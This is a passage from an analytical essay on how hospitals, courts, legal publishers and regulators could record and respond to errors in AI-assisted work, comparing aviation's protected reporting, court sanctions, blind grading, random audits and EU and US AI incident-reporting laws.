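These terms separate blame from data collection. The FAA can record that a pilot broke a rule, while NASA, which collects the reports, has no say in the punishment. An FAA official disgusted by a pilot's conduct could not change what NASA records.

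Amy Edmondson's 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* shows why a low number of recorded errors can be a bad sign. She compared eight hospital nursing units, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors, but the units whose staff thought more highly of their managers had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who didn't know the error counts, judged how openly staff in each unit discussed mistakes, and the more open units tended to have higher counts. Edmondson concluded that good leadership probably made people more willing to reveal errors, not more likely to make them. The sample was small, but the warning also applies to AI, because a department that talks freely about its software's mistakes may have a worse record than one that hides them.

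The main weakness of voluntary reports is that nobody knows what share of errors they cover, so they can't give an error rate. They are better at showing which kinds of error occur.

### When the reporter skipped a check

The aviation terms would not protect the doctor in hospital B. Her patient was injured, which counts as the equivalent of an accident. The FAA's first condition would also be hard to meet, because she chose not to read the letter, even though she didn't intend the wrong dose. A pilot who misreads a dial is in a better position than one who decides to skip the checklist. Generative AI produces many cases like the skipped checklist, because its errors mostly get through when somebody hasn't checked.

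Protection could still cover most of the errors a hospital needs to hear about. Suppose AI drafts contain 20 wrong doses in a month. Doctors catch 15, and one of the five that get through injures a patient. A hospital that investigates only injuries learns about one error in 20. The doctors who caught the 15 did nothing wrong, and a button in the software might be enough to get them to report. Protection matters more for the four wrong doses that went out and did no harm, because reporting one means admitting to a missed check.

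The five-year condition is a reasonable answer to the objection that protection lets careless doctors off, since a doctor would be forgiven for signing one letter unread but not for making a habit of it. The protection should also be the same for errors made without AI. Doctors would have a reason to blame the software for their own mistakes if a hospital forgave only AI errors, and to hide their AI use if it forgave only human errors.

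Lawyers who admit errors to a court can be much less certain of lenient treatment. Fucile explains in *Fessing Up* that American ethics rules require lawyers to correct a false statement of law once they discover it, but that in almost every AI case the court or the opposing lawyers found the error first. Apologies after discovery had mixed results. In *United States v. Cohen*, the judge accepted the lawyer's apology and imposed no sanction. In *Smith v. Farwell*, a Massachusetts judge appreciated the lawyer's candour but still fined him $2,000. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge noted a quick and sincere apology but threw out an expert witness's statement.

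Leniency of this kind rewards honesty about errors that a court already knows about. The aviation programme also brings in reports of errors that nobody else would have found, partly because pilots know the terms in advance. Suppose a lawyer finds an invented case in a brief she filed last week. If staying silent carries a 30% chance of a $5,000 fine, silence costs her $1,500 on average. A court that wants her to report the error has to fine her less than that and tell her so beforehand, so the $2,000 fine in *Farwell* would be too high.

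### Rules about the error or rules about the tool

Some American courts require lawyers to disclose whether they used AI. Several Florida judicial circuits did too, until the state's highest court replaced their rules in June 2026. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) now treats anyone who signs a court filing, with or without a lawyer, as representing that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving signers who get this wrong a chance to respond, judges can reprimand them, make them pay costs or dismiss the case. Lower courts may no longer require disclosure of AI use, but they may warn people about AI's pitfalls and regulate their own staff's use of it.

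The Florida court changed the rule because of generative AI, but the rule applies equally whether the material came from a chatbot, a paralegal or an old brief. A judge can therefore penalise an invented case without establishing where it came from. This removes one reason to lie about AI use and leaves less room for a judge's dislike of AI to affect the outcome.

The new part of the rule may be too strict, because it doesn't include the qualification found in another part, which asks signers to vouch for their arguments only "to the best of" their knowledge. Under a literal reading, a lawyer who looks up every case but mistypes a page number has broken the rule, although the judge need not impose a penalty. The wording may also be too loose, since a lawyer who cites a real case for something it didn't decide may be able to argue that the citation was accurate. The rule is less than six months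 old, so it's too early to tell whether it has reduced errors.

The best argument for disclosure rules is that they could supply the missing number of uses. If every filing truthfully stated whether its author had used AI, a court could compare error rates with and without it. But the disclosure penalty gives people a reason to hide their AI use, which would distort the comparison. A court could reduce this problem by sending disclosures to a statistician instead of the judge and promising not to use them in any penalty. Florida's rule, by contrast, treats errors alike but collects no information about the tools that caused them.

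Legal publishers face a similar choice when they label decisions that discuss false citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw labels the citations "likely generated by AI tools". Its competitor Lexis calls them "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" in a new notice, and plans to tell readers whether the case, its name, the quotation or the claimed ruling is fictional. The Lexis wording is better for counting AI errors later, because judges sometimes wrongly suspect AI.

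The labels exist because a court penalty once put more false material into legal databases. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his sanctions order, and Lexis and Westlaw initially included its full text, with links to other invented cases. They removed the text within days. The record still differs between databases. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had labelled 889 decisions and Westlaw 797.

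### Judging the error first and auditing at random

An inquiry can also withhold the source of an error from its members until they have judged how serious it was. Hospital B's panel would first see the drug, the dose given, the correct dose and what happened to the patient, and would write down a grade for severity. It would then learn that AI had drafted the letter and that the doctor hadn't read it, because it needs those facts to assign blame. The panel should also wait until then to learn the tool's error rate, which matters for blame and changed mock jurors' verdicts.

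The experiments by Tariq and colleagues are good evidence of the problem that blind grading addresses. None of the studies discussed so far tested whether blind grading improves a real inquiry's decisions, but a hospital could test it cheaply. If panel members grade 40 past incidents blind and grade them again after learning which ones involved AI, any rise in grades that occurs only for the AI cases measures their distortion.

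Institutions can't always hide from graders whether a person or software made an error. In a small hospital, everyone may know which department uses the software. Some errors also make their source obvious, as an invented court case usually does. Blind grading should work best for errors that people and software both make, such as a doubled dose.

Investigating a single letter can't show how often letters are wrong, so the hospital needs to check a random sample of all the letters it sends against the patients' notes. Auditors should not know which letters AI drafted. The hospital can add that information afterwards from its software's logs, which are more reliable than asking the letters' writers, though the logs will miss a doctor who uses a chatbot on her phone.

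Auditors may still read one kind of letter more carefully, because AI drafts can have a recognisable style. The hospital can check for this by planting wrong doses in copies of letters, much as Liu and colleagues planted false citations in old briefs. If auditors catch 90% of the planted errors in AI letters and 60% in the others, the hospital can divide each group's recorded error rate by its catch rate. In the earlier example, this would correct the misleading 3.6% for AI letters to the true 4%, and the misleading 3.0% for the others to the true 5%.

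The main objection is the time that checking takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 5%, at the usual significance threshold, a hospital would have to check about 6,700 letters of each kind. At five minutes a letter, that takes more than 1,100 hours. Telling 2% from 6% takes only about 370 letters of each kind, or some 60 hours. A single hospital can therefore find out whether a tool is much worse than its doctors, but it would need to pool its audits with other hospitals to detect a small difference.

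### Laws that require reports of AI incidents

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers companies that provide "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, policing and the courts, and some AI in regulated products. California and New York have passed similar laws for developers of the largest models.

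| Law | Starts | What triggers a report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophes and near-catastrophes, such as loss of control of a model that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
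| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar events | 72 hours |

The European Union's reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, set out in Article 73 of the AI Act, has no practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It didn't postpone Article 73 itself, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a copy of the text on a reference site, still gives August 2026 as the start date. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for the reporting duty too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from summer 2026, says the European Commission had not yet published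 its final guidance on reporting.

Hospital B's letter would probably never reach a regulator through Article 73. Letter-drafting software doesn't clearly fit any of the listed uses. If it counted as a medical device, Article 73 would require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical devices have their own reporting rules.

Even for systems that are covered, a provider could argue that the user was at fault. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". But it includes misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen, and its examples of reportable harm include a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because AI misread a scan. Providers can foresee that people will sign AI drafts without reading them, so the final guidance should state that the resulting errors are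 reportable. Otherwise regulators' records could miss AI errors, as happened when the NHS put a London practice's false diabetes diagnosis down to human error.

The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has spaces for the software version, the likely cause, the corrective action and the estimated number of users affected, but not for the total number of uses or how often people make the same mistake without AI. If two recruitment tools each prompted five reports, regulators couldn't tell from the forms that one had processed 10,000 applications and the other a million. The form does borrow one good idea from protected reporting by stating that filing it is not a conclusion that the AI failed.

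California's reports will not supply these numbers either. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model (one of the most powerful AI models). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though CalMatters (2025) reports that the state will publish an anonymised summary from 2027. New York's reports are also exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The New York law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An invented citation or a wrong dose would fall far below that. Illinois has a similar law that begins in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration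 Portal* (2026).

AI incident reports without a human baseline are easy to misread, especially for people who already distrust the technology. But regulators could fairly object that these laws exist to give early warning of disasters, and that a company reporting a death within ten days shouldn't also have to produce a study of human error. In the EU, post-sale monitoring would be a more suitable way to collect the missing numbers. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor how their products perform after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on this, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could ask for the number of uses and the best available error rate of people doing the same task.

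### Leniency and deterrence

Protecting people who report errors may make them less careful. Suppose a hospital's AI drafts contain 20 wrong doses a month, and doctors notice every wrong dose in the drafts they read. Under strict penalties, they read 80% of drafts, so four wrong doses reach patients. They report only a tenth of the 16 they catch, so the hospital hears of one or two, too few to reveal a pattern. Under lenient rules, they read 70% of drafts, so six wrong doses reach patients, but they report more than half of the 14 they catch. If those reports help the supplier halve the number of wrong drafts, only three wrong doses a month reach patients. If the supplier ignores the reports, six still do, two more than under strict penalties. Lenient rules therefore protect patients better only if the supplier's fix removes more than a third of the wrong doses.

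Leniency therefore matters more when only the people involved know about an error and when someone can act on what they report. Both conditions are likely to hold for faults in widely used software, where one doctor's report can protect patients in every hospital that uses it. Leniency also matters more for a new tool, because its faults are still unknown.

Deterrence matters more when others will find the error anyway and it is easy to avoid, as with invented court cases. Courts already know that chatbots invent cases, so they learn little about the software from another confession.

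An institution can also punish hidden errors more heavily than reported ones, as the FAA does. A hospital that did this would need penalties it could waive, and audits, without which it would rarely discover hidden errors. Leniency reveals little after an accident, because investigators will examine a crash whether or not the pilot files a report with NASA. The same is true when a patient returns to hospital with a bleed.
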